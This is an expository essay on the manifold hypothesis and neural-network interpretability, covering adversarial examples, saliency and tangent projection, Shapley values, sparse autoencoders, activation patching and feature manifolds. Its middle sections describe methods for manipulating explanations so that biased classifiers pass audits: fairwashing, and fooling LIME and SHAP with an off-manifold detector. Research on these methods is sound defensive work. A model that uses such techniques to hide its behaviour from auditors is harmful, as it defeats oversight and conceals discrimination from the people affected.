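Restricting attention to realistic inputs doesn't exclude every adversarial example, as Stutz and colleagues showed in 2018. But they also found that an ordinary attack does leave the manifold. They generated pictures of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them by known amounts, so they knew the manifold exactly. They then ran an attack that could change any pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, and looked for the picture on the manifold closest to each adversarial example, with the same letter and font. It was almost always the original, so the attack had moved at nearly a right angle to the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) later reported the same for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although it had to approximate those manifolds with autoencoders.

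Stutz and colleagues also attacked the networks with images that stayed on the manifold. They altered a picture's latent coordinates, such as the rotation of a letter, rather than its pixels, and searched for small changes that would make the classifier wrong. For handwriting and clothing, they had to learn the manifold of each class with a generative model. The search was harder than an ordinary attack but still succeeded. The changes it found were things like a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover, rather than faint noise.

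On-manifold failures are mistakes on realistic inputs. When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 pictures, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often as test error fell, but ordinary attacks on the same networks succeeded about as often as before. Adding realistic training data therefore helps against failures on the manifold but does little about failures off it.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found a similar division when it trained networks on adversarial examples. It used the directions of greatest variance as a rough approximation of the manifold. Training on changes within the top 100 directions gave the best accuracy on ordinary test images, 96.17 per cent. Training on changes in the low-variance directions did not have this benefit, but it gave a robust accuracy of 42.89 per cent, compared with 24.60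 per cent for standard adversarial training.

It is harder to judge whether a picture's old label still applies when the changes stay on the manifold, because enough realistic changes turn a 5 into a 6. *NatADiff* (2025) makes natural-looking adversarial images with a diffusion model and finds that they contain more contextual cues from the wrong class as they approach the classifier's boundary. A person may also make some of the resulting errors.

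### Rare inputs and changing conditions

An on-manifold failure can matter even if nobody attacks the network. Suppose a classifier fails on a kind of photograph that makes up one in 100,000 of those it receives. A tester would need a random sample of about 300,000 photographs to have a 95 per cent chance of including one example, while a service that handles a million photographs a day would get about ten. These photographs are all realistic, so studying only the manifold doesn't make them easier to find.

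A search through latent coordinates, like that of Stutz and colleagues, can find such failures faster than random sampling, but only on inputs that the generative model can produce. When Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on the failures they found, accuracy improved considerably on the artificial letters, where they knew the manifold. On pictures of clothing, where the learned manifold was less accurate, the benefit disappeared, but it returned when they used rotations, shifts and other transformations they already knew to be realistic. A kind of scene too rare to appear in the test set is likely to be missing from the generative model too, because there are few examples to learn from.

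Conditions can also change after training. Suppose a network learns from scans with a black margin, and a new scanner then prints the date there. Those pixels never varied in the training data, so by Melamed and colleagues' argument, the weights attached to them may still have their random starting values. The new scans are realistic and every user now submits them, but a description of the network on the old manifold would not cover its behaviour on them. Studying only realistic inputs therefore requires a manifold that covers future conditions as well as past ones, which no dataset can supply.

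### Typical behaviour and guarantees

Someone who wants to explain why a network usually labels dogs correctly, or to estimate its average accuracy under stable conditions, can reasonably ignore unrealistic inputs. Someone looking for rare failures can also stay on the manifold, as long as they search it instead of relying on a sample.

A guarantee against attackers doesn't have to cover all of input space, but it has to cover at least the unrealistic inputs close to realistic ones, and there are very many of these. If an attacker can shift each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by up to eight brightness levels in either direction, each value has 17 possible settings, so a single picture has 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, versions. The exponent 3,072 is the ambient dimension, so a low intrinsic dimension wouldn't reduce this number.

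The robust accuracies that Salvatore and colleagues use don't provide such a guarantee either. A picture counts as safe if a set of strong attacks all fail on it, so a better attack could lower the score. A guarantee needs a proof that covers all 10^3,780 versions at once, which requires some knowledge of how the network computes its answer.

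## What follows for explanations of single predictions

Someone who wants to know why a network labelled one photograph "dog" doesn't need to survey all realistic photographs. Saliency maps avoid the curse of dimensionality in this way. The simplest saliency map shows the gradient at that photograph, which takes little compute whether photographs vary in 40 ways or 4,000.

A saliency map for a picture of an empty street does not reliably explain the network's prediction for the same street with a dog in it. If the manifold has many dimensions, it is also harder to tell which part of the gradient corresponds to realistic changes.

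### A gradient that points off the manifold

Consider a network with only two inputs, the brightness values x₁ and x₂ of two neighbouring pixels. In realistic pictures, the two pixels are always equally bright, so realistic inputs lie on the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. The network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂.

On the diagonal, the output is the brightness the pixels share. But the gradient is (3, −2), so a saliency map would make the first pixel appear to count for the label and the second against it. Following the gradient would brighten the first pixel and darken the second, which never happens in a realistic picture.

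The tangent space here is the diagonal direction, t = (1, 1)/√2. Projecting the gradient onto it gives

((3, −2) · t) t = (½, ½).

According to the projected gradient, brightening both pixels together raises the output, and both pixels contribute equally. The projection removes (2.5, −2.5), which accounts for 96 per cent of the original gradient's squared length.

A network that returns x₁ gives the same outputs on the diagonal. Its gradient is (1, 0), and its projection is again (½, ½). Projection therefore gives the same explanation for any two networks that agree on all realistic inputs. But it also hides that this network never uses the second pixel.

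### Whether maps near the tangent space make more sense

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues propose that attributions are more structured and explanatory the more closely they align with the tangent space. They reason that moving an image in a tangent direction produces another realistic image, which people can interpret, while moving it in a perpendicular direction produces an unnatural one. They measure alignment by dividing the length of the attribution's projection onto the tangent space by the length of the attribution itself, which gives 1 for an attribution in the tangent space and 0 for one perpendicular to it. For the gradient (3, −2), this ratio is about 0.2.

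A random direction also lies partly in the tangent space. If the manifold has d dimensions and the input space has D, a random vector scores about

√(d/D).

Bordt and colleagues therefore count an attribution as related to the manifold only if it scores clearly higher than this.

The tangent spaces came from trained autoencoders. For one set of handwritten digits, a decoder with ten latent coordinates generated new 32 by 32 pictures. Because every picture came from the decoder, the tangent space at each one could be computed exactly. For CIFAR-10, an autoencoder with 144 latent coordinates reconstructed the original photographs, and the reconstructions were used in their place. In both cases, the classifier was trained on the autoencoder's images.

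They tested the plain gradient and three other attribution methods on six datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of retinas. Input × Gradient multiplies each component of the gradient by the pixel's value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the input image, then multiplies each component by the difference between the two images. All four methods beat the random score on every dataset, and the plain gradient always scored lowest. Training a network to resist adversarial examples helped more than changing the attribution method. On the digits, it raised the gradient's average score from 0.31 to 0.68, compared with 0.40 for Input × Gradient on an ordinary network.

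Bordt and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps and asked which one highlighted the object better (for CIFAR-10) or looked more structured (for the digits).

| Pair of maps | Times shown | Chose the less aligned map | Chose the more aligned map | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient and Input × Gradient | 300 | 36 | 217 | 0.27 and 0.43 |
| Digits, perpendicular part and tangent part | 600 | 0 | 580 | 0 and 1 |
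| Digits, two attributions for one image | 600 | 143 | 315 | 0.32 and 0.38 |

This is good evidence that people prefer aligned maps, but a map can highlight the dog even if the network relied on the grass. Bordt and colleagues propose alignment only as a necessary condition for an explanation, not a sufficient one, since a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured but has nothing to do with the network. The 2023 version of their paper replaces "structured and explanatory" with "perceptually-aligned", a more modest claim that fits the user study better. They also prove that a classifier can be right on every test image while nearly half of its gradients are perpendicular to the manifold, so accuracy alone doesn't guarantee alignment.

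Bordt and colleagues point out that the measure works only if the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space. With 144 dimensions out of 3,072, a random vector scores 0.22, not much less than the plain gradient's average of 0.27 in the user study. If the dimension were about a quarter of the number of pixels, as Guth and colleagues' denoising errors suggest at moderate noise, a random vector would score about 0.5. Bordt and colleagues also chose the numbers of dimensions, 10 and 144, when they designed the autoencoders. Real handwritten digits may vary in more than ten ways, and projecting onto a tangent space with too few dimensions discards some realistic changes.

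Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) connected alignment to robustness in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They proved that for very small random noise, the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length equals the off-manifold share of the network's squared response. For the network 3x₁ − 2x₂, both shares are 96 per cent. Aligning the gradient with the tangent space therefore amounts to making the network less sensitive to unrealistic changes.

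They then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to increasing levels of robustness, using three methods. Moderate robustness reduced the response to off-manifold noise but hardly affected the response to on-manifold noise. The moderately robust networks also had the most natural-looking gradients, judged by similarity to a diffusion model's score. Greater robustness also suppressed the response to realistic changes, and accuracy fell steeply.

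Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the tangent space of the data is the wrong target, because it includes every realistic change, even those with no bearing on the label, such as a different carpet behind a cat. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier contains only changes to the parts of the image that carry information about the label. To test this, they added the letter "A" to pictures of digits. Noise on the letter affected an ordinary network less than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

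This correction could reduce the number of directions that matter, perhaps considerably, but it requires finding out which directions carry information about the label. Srinivas and colleagues note that when the categories are many and varied, the background may be informative too, and then even an ideal classifier's gradient would highlight the whole image.

### Changing the explanation but not the predictions

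Adding c × (x₁ − x₂) to the two-pixel network doesn't change its output on the diagonal for any c, but it changes the gradient by (c, −c). A dishonest developer could choose c to get the saliency map they want. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, by Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, gives the example of a bank that decides on loans mainly by gender. Its classifier weights gender by 0.9 and income by 0.1, which an auditor would notice immediately. The bank then adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 40 per cent of income. Since 0.4 × income − tax is always zero, the bank can add a thousand times this expression to the classifier's score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so the decisions now appear to depend only on money. Projecting either set of weights onto the tangent space gives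 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, which exposes the discrimination.

Anders and colleagues also retrained image classifiers so that their saliency maps showed the number 42 instead of the relevant pixels. Accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent. A single manipulated network produced misleading maps with the plain gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

Their theorem limits the average squared difference between the manipulated map and the target to d/D, if all components are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this limit is 0.0003 if the manifold has 43 dimensions and 0.002 if it has 260. The gradient can therefore be almost entirely open to manipulation even when the manifold has far too many dimensions to enumerate. If the manifold's dimension were a quarter of D, the limit would be 0.25. Two random maps have an average squared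 difference of about 0.17, so the theorem would no longer guarantee that the manipulated map resembles the target.

Projection worked well as a defence in their experiments: the original and manipulated networks had similar projected maps, and manipulating the projected maps directly was considerably harder. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the researchers estimated each tangent space by fitting a flat surface to a picture's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 pictures were too far apart for this, so they used an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe estimating tangent spaces for ImageNet as challenging and computationally demanding. A flat surface with 260 dimensions needs at least 260 neighbours close enough for the manifold to look flat, and no photograph in a realistic dataset is likely to have that many.

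Diffusion models offer newer ways to estimate tangent spaces. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) separates tangent from perpendicular directions by how the score changes around an image. *GeoEdit* (2026) generates slight variations of an image and finds the directions in which they spread the most. Both methods were developed for interpolating or editing images, where a few good directions can be enough. *GeoEdit* bounds the error when it finds no more directions than the manifold has dimensions. But an explanation needs every tangent direction. If an estimate found 50 of 260, projecting onto those 50 would hide the network's response to the other 210.

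People can also manipulate explanations other than gradients. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution tools, change some of an input's values, record the outputs and fit a simple model to the results. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that many of the changed inputs look unlike real data. They trained a detector to recognize such inputs and used it to switch between two classifiers, one that decided by race or gender alone when an input looked real and one that used a harmless feature when it didn't.

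The table shows how often this attack removed the sensitive feature from the top of the ranking when the system used one harmless feature. The last two columns show how often the system's predictions still matched those of the original biased classifier.

| Data | Removed from top, LIME | Removed from top, SHAP | Same predictions, LIME attack | Same predictions, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
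| Criminal defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Crime rates in US communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attack on LIME worked almost perfectly. The attack on SHAP worked less well because its detector mistook some real cases for artificial ones, which changed the predictions for those cases. Slack and colleagues found that an attack succeeds only if the detector is reasonably accurate. Accurate detection is probably easier with photographs than with tables, because a patch pasted in from another image breaks many regularities at once.

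An attacker can also change the image instead of the network. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered ImageNet photographs in ways people could hardly see. The network's output stayed almost the same, but the saliency map of a dog, for example, came to match that of a cat. The attack worked on six attribution methods.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result by curvature. The images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it can turn the gradient a long way. The change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. ReLU networks have kinks where the curvature is unlimited, so they replace ReLU with a smoother function when computing the saliency map. This makes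 the maps much harder to manipulate, but the maps then describe a slightly different network from the one in use. The experiment also shows that a saliency map may describe the network only very close to the image it was computed for. If a map can change completely when the image changes too little to see, it is a poor guide to how the network treats other photographs of dogs.

### Two inputs that always agree

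Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. An input's share is the average change in the expected output when that input is revealed, taken over every order in which the inputs can be revealed one at a time. Computing the expected output while some inputs are hidden requires filling them in, and researchers disagree about how to do this.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and the average output is ½, so the explanation has to divide the difference of ½ between the two inputs. One can fill in a hidden input either with a value that is realistic given the inputs already revealed, or with a value chosen independently of them.

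| Inputs revealed | Expected output, realistic filling | Expected output, independent filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ½ | ½ |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With realistic filling, revealing the second input before the first raises the expected output by ½, because it also reveals the first input. Revealing it after the first adds nothing. The second input's average over the two orders is therefore ¼, and the first input also gets ¼. With independent filling, revealing the second input never changes the expected output, so it gets 0 and the first input gets ½. The realistic method gives both inputs equal credit, as tangent projection did for the two pixels.

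Janzing and colleagues defend independent filling. They treat the inputs as causes of the output and ask what would happen if someone set one of them by hand. Setting one number in a computer doesn't change the others, even if the quantities they represent always agree in the world. Independent filling therefore measures how much the output depends on one input when the other inputs don't respond to it. An engineer would need to know this to work out how much damage a broken sensor would do.

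In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues defend realistic filling, which instead measures how much knowing an input tells us about the output. They trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the input for sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of people, and still treated men and women much as before. Yet the Shapley value for sex fell to zero with independent filling, while it changed little with realistic filling.

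An auditor who cares about differences in outcomes would learn more from the realistic values. But these values can't show that the network uses the input for sex. If men and women tend to have different jobs, sex would get some credit even if the network used only occupation.

Independent filling can also produce wrong explanations in practice. Frye and colleagues generated data points with 20 values that were normally all close to 0 or all close to 1. In outliers, the first five values were close to the other number. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank those five values highest. With independent filling, between a quarter and two thirds of explanations got this ranking wrong, depending on the amount of noise, because mixing values from different points creates new outliers. Realistic filling failed far less often. If a model behaves erratically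 on impossible combinations of inputs, the effect of setting one input by hand may be well defined but of little interest.

The same disagreement continues in recent work. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two models that give the same outputs on all the data, although only one has a formula that depends on a certain input. Four gradient methods give that input some credit in the model that depends on it, which the paper counts as an error. The credit is correct for someone who wants to know what happens when only that input changes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features requires causal context.

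Hidden inputs are much harder to fill in realistically when the manifold has many dimensions. With ten yes-or-no inputs, Frye and colleagues could look up matching cases in the data. But when half of a photograph's pixels are hidden, no other photograph will match the visible half exactly, and the hidden half may vary in hundreds of ways. Frye and colleagues therefore train either a generative model to fill in the hidden values or a network to predict the expected output directly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that somebody must then check whether this additional model is valid.

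### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a realistic variation of a photograph that changes the network's output. For example, giving the dog in a photograph pointed ears might change the label from "dog" to "fox". Searching over pixels usually produces an adversarial example, so researchers search over the latent coordinates of a generative model instead.

Suppose the columns of a matrix J record how the image changes with each latent coordinate, and v is the gradient of the quantity to be reduced, such as the network's confidence in "dog". If one measures latent steps by how much they change the image, a small step of size λ changes the image by

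−λ J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ v.

The matrix J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ projects onto the tangent space. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of search for a counterfactual follows gradient descent on the generator's manifold, with an error proportional to λ². The search can therefore move far from the original photograph, but it follows only one path. On a manifold with hundreds of dimensions, changing the dog's coat or the lighting might also change the label, and a single counterfactual wouldn't show this.

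The result also depends on what the generator has learned. If most dogs in its training data stand on grass and most cats on carpet, turning a cat into a dog may also turn the carpet into grass. Nobody can then tell from the two pictures whether the label changed because of the animal or the floor. A researcher can check by changing only the floor, if the generator allows it. Features that the generator never draws are harder to notice. If it can't produce the stamp that one hospital puts on its scans, none of its counterfactuals will reveal that the network relies on the stamp.

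*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses counterfactuals as baselines for Integrated Gradients on medical data. Each baseline is a generated version of the same patient without the disease, because a black image doesn't represent a healthy patient. The paper proves that with a perfect counterfactual, only the diseased parts get any attribution, and that a closer approximation to it has a smaller upper bound on its error.

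However, the first result follows from the formula for Integrated Gradients, whatever the network does. The method scores each pixel by multiplying its average gradient by the difference between its values in the image and the baseline, so every pixel that the generator leaves unchanged gets zero. Even if the network relied entirely on the hospital's stamp, the map would show no attribution there. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images, so a total close to zero would suggest that the network had ignored the disease.

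Integrated Gradients also needs a path between the images, and a straight line can pass through unrealistic averages, such as the picture with two dim discs. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead follows a curve on an autoencoder's manifold, but trains the classifier on the autoencoder's reconstructions. A later comparison in *FRInGe* (2026) also uses reconstructions as the endpoints for this method, so the attributions leave out any detail the autoencoder lost. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) chooses a path based on how the explained network responds. This needs no generator, but it doesn't require the images along the path to be realistic.

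Zhang and Lin (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, learn the path from data with a generative model that gradually turns reference images into realistic ones. They derive limits on how much the generative model's errors can change the attributions, and a second round of training made the attributions more consistent between runs. This consistency is useful, but two generators trained on the same photographs can share the same gaps. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) found that the way distance between data points is measured can change explanations even when predictive performance stays similar, and recommends that researchers report this choice along with the model.

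## What follows for methods that examine a network's internals

Someone who wants to explain a network only on the data manifold could reply to Olah that only the variation the network responds to needs explaining, and that this variation could have far fewer dimensions than the photographs do. Photographs may vary in hundreds of ways, but a network that recognizes dogs should ignore most of them, such as the pattern of the carpet. Researchers can look for such a reduction by measuring dimension at each layer of the network.

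### Dimension across the layers of a vision network

Each photograph produces a list of activations at every layer, so a collection of photographs produces a cloud of points in each layer. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) measured the dimension of these clouds in 14 networks trained on ImageNet, applying the TwoNN estimator to 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories.

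The dimension generally rose in the early layers and then fell. In the two main families of networks, VGG and ResNet, it peaked at 100 to 120, between a fifth and two fifths of the way through, and ended at roughly ten. Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer from about 2,000 photographs from all categories. The estimates ranged from 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for the older AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 neurons. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer made fewer errors on new photographs, and the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94. In untrained networks, the dimension stayed nearly constant across layers. In a small network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, the dimension rose towards the output.

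The early rise is puzzling because a layer's activations depend only on the photograph, so if the photographs vary in d ways, the activations can vary in at most d. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) notes that the rise seems to contradict a theoretical result that the rank of a network's representations never increases with depth.

The contradiction disappears if the estimate at the input is too low. Ansuini and colleagues showed how this can happen by brightening all the pixels in each MNIST picture by the same random amount. The pictures now varied in one more way, but their estimated dimension fell from 13 to 3, because differences in brightness dominated the distances between them. A network trained on these pictures had the rise and fall, while one trained on ordinary MNIST had no early rise. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023),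 which introduced the random hierarchy model, similarly warns that an estimator will return a dimension of one if one coordinate of a manifold is stretched far enough.

If this explanation is right, the peak is better evidence of how many ways the photographs vary than the estimate at the input. Activations that vary in 100 ways can only come from photographs that vary in at least 100 ways, which is more than twice Pope and colleagues' highest estimate for ImageNet. Ansuini and colleagues treat their values above about 20 as lower bounds, so the true figure may be higher. But fine noise in the activations can inflate such estimates, so 100 is not a firm minimum.

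*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) later confirmed the rise and fall in dimension with three estimators in four networks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) repeated the measurement on ResNet-152 with 90,000 photographs. The dimension at the output ranged from 13 to 29 across 895 categories, but it was very little related to how accurately the network labelled each category. The correlation of 0.94 with accuracy therefore holds between networks, not between categories within one network.

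Doimo also examined Image GPT, which generates pictures pixel by pixel. The dimension of its representations was about the same at the output as at the input, and in the largest version it peaked twice, dropping to about 24 in between. The fall in dimension towards the output of classifiers therefore seems to depend on their task, since a generator has to produce a complete picture.

Even for a classifier, a low dimension in the last hidden layer does little to help explain the network. Only one linear step separates that layer from the scores for each label, and a linear step is easy to describe in 12 dimensions or in 1,200. It is harder to explain how the earlier layers get from photographs that vary in a hundred or more ways to 12 dimensions. A network that ignores where a dog stands still has to recognize the dog wherever it stands, and the last hidden layer doesn't show how it does this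 or where it fails. Nobody knows in advance which variation a network ignores, so explaining the network includes finding that out.

### Many features, few at a time

Olah instead proposes splitting activations into features, much as programmers divide memory into variables. Suppose a layer represents 10,000 features and each photograph activates 50 of them. There are about 10^135 possible sets of 50, but if each feature means the same thing regardless of which others are active, researchers only have to understand the 10,000 features.

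This doesn't require the activations to have a low dimension. The strengths of 50 active features can vary independently, so each of the 10^135 possible sets of 50 forms its own 50-dimensional piece. The result resembles the union of manifolds that Brown and colleagues proposed for images, except that all the pieces are built from the same 10,000 features.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. The first step is difficult because neurons, like attention heads, often respond to several unrelated things, probably as a result of superposition. (An attention head is a component that copies information from some tokens to others.)

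With superposition, two neurons can represent three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−½, √3/2), c = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. If only the first feature is active, reading the activations along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative values to zero, as ReLU does, leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. With thousands of neurons, many more directions fit at nearly right angles, which makes the errors smaller.

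The best direction for detecting a feature may also differ from the direction that represents it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the two can be almost perpendicular unless the vectors' lengths are restricted. Pushing a network's activations along a direction that reliably detects dogs may therefore be a poor way to make the network act as if it had seen a dog.

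### What sparse autoencoders miss

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the features from the activations alone. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature strengths z, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs x from them:

z = ReLU(xW), x̂ = zD

Each row of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W and D to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping few features active. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what the features are, and they usually name them after training by looking at inputs that activate them.

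In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The autoencoders had 8 or 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, with a target of 64 to 256 active at a time. They analysed only the autoencoders that captured more than 85 per cent of the variance.

A more basic problem is that each feature is a straight direction, while the activations for quantities such as years, temperatures and colours form curves or surfaces. A circle lies in a plane, so a few features that span the plane could describe every point on it. But the autoencoders spread each curve over many more features than necessary, some of them partly redundant, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. With calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every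 ten years, while others responded to the decade. Both patterns are real, but neither alone is enough to show that the years form a curve.

Results differ between quantities. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examined how deeply text is nested inside brackets and found that, in the language model Gemma-2-2B, many of the relevant features each responded most strongly at a particular depth, so together they covered the range in order. The features for number size formed no orderly series, even though a simple linear classifier could recover number size from the activations.

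Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved representations explain two known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. In their account, different training runs can find different features because there are many ways to divide up a curve, and pushing along a single feature often works badly because moving in a straight line leaves the curve. This explanation is plausible, but other causes could produce the same problems.

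### The data behind a feature's name

Splitting activations into features means researchers don't have to examine every combination, but they still need data to find and name the features. Bhalla and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 500 million tokens. A feature that appears once in a million tokens would appear about 500 times. Two such features that occur independently would appear together only once in 10^12 tokens, so the training text would probably never contain both. If each feature keeps its meaning when combined with others, the autoencoder can still describe a text that contains both. This is an advantage over sampling the data manifold, where researchers have to guess what happens between the samples. But a feature that appears once in ten billion tokens will probably be missing from the autoencoder.

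The name given to a neuron or direction can also be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. A neuron's top sentences could share an obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. The same happened for directions, which are combinations of neurons, so studying them instead of single neurons didn't solve the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow range of English that each common dataset covers and partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space.

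Suppose a neuron responds to both sport and law. Researchers will call it a sport neuron if they study it only on match reports, or a law neuron if they study it only on court rulings. Either name would predict the neuron's behaviour fairly well on the dataset used to choose it. Using several datasets makes this mistake less likely, but the neuron may also respond to a third subject that none of them include.

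Researchers who read a network's parameters still have to choose realistic inputs. The parameters determine what a neuron does on every possible input, but people interpret them using names for the network's parts, and those names come from a sample of inputs. The sample has to include each meaning of each part, but not every combination of parts, which would take far more inputs.

### Activations that no input produces

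To test whether a feature has the role it is named for, researchers change it and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace part of the network's activations with values from a different input. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations. Both can produce internal states that no real input would cause. The experiment then has the same weakness as attributions based on patchwork images, because it may test the network in states where training did little to constrain its behavior.

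Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching can seem to confirm a false explanation. A network with three neurons, much like a toy example of theirs, is enough to see why. For an input x, the neurons take the values

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

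Now suppose a researcher believes that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the information. To test this, they run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value along that direction from x = 5. The two activation vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is what the researcher would see if the explanation were correct, although the direction doesn't include the third neuron. The patch worked by giving the second neuron a value of 2, which no input does.

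*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds that common interventions often move activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive, as in the three-neuron network. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by training the intervention to keep activations closer to natural ones.

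A simpler remedy is to substitute activations from real inputs. If researchers replace a whole layer's activations with those from another sentence, the later layers receive a state that a real input produced. But the network then just produces its output for the other sentence, so researchers learn nothing about the individual parts of that layer. To learn about one part, they have to replace only that part, and the resulting combination of activations may again be one that no real input produces.

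Researchers can reduce the mismatch by using pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, such as the same sentence with "Monday" and "Tuesday". However, they have to write or find these pairs, and can test only the combinations they thought to include. Averaging activations over many inputs is easier, but the average may be a state that no input produces.

### How a language model keeps track of line length

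Studying feature manifolds is a middle ground between mapping the whole data manifold and splitting everything into separate directions. A feature manifold is the curve or surface that a single quantity follows in a network's activations. People can study such a curve from one end to the other, even though the activations as a whole may vary in a great many dimensions. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes feature manifolds this way because they capture curved structure but people can still inspect them. It reports that language models represent the positions of stars on the two-dimensional surface of a sphere.

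Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made the idea prominent with *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found that activations for the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, as do those for the months. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) defined feature manifolds more formally in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They proposed that the angles between activation vectors encode how the values of a concept relate to one another, and they found clear curves for colours, years and dates.

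*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) follows such curves through an entire computation, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text with a fixed width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more with its space and full stop. The model should start a new line. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out the length of the line, the limit and the length of the next word.

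Gurnee and colleagues broke ordinary prose into lines at 28 different widths, from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's activations at an early layer. These 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. The curve itself has only one dimension, the character count. Ten features from a dictionary of ten million cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at a time.

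If 150 counts were represented along a straight line, either the vectors for high counts would be very long or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. A curve can keep the vectors similar in length and still separate neighbours.

A curve also makes it easy to compare two quantities. As a simplification, imagine that the counts lie around a circle, with count i at angle iδ, and that the line widths lie around the same circle, with width k at angle kδ. If the network rotates the counts by an angle φ, the dot product of a count and a width is

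cos((k − i)δ − φ).

The dot product is largest when k − i, the number of characters left, equals φ/δ. A single rotation can therefore detect that a line of text is, say, five characters from its end, whatever its width. If i and k were represented along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which doesn't peak at any particular distance from the end.

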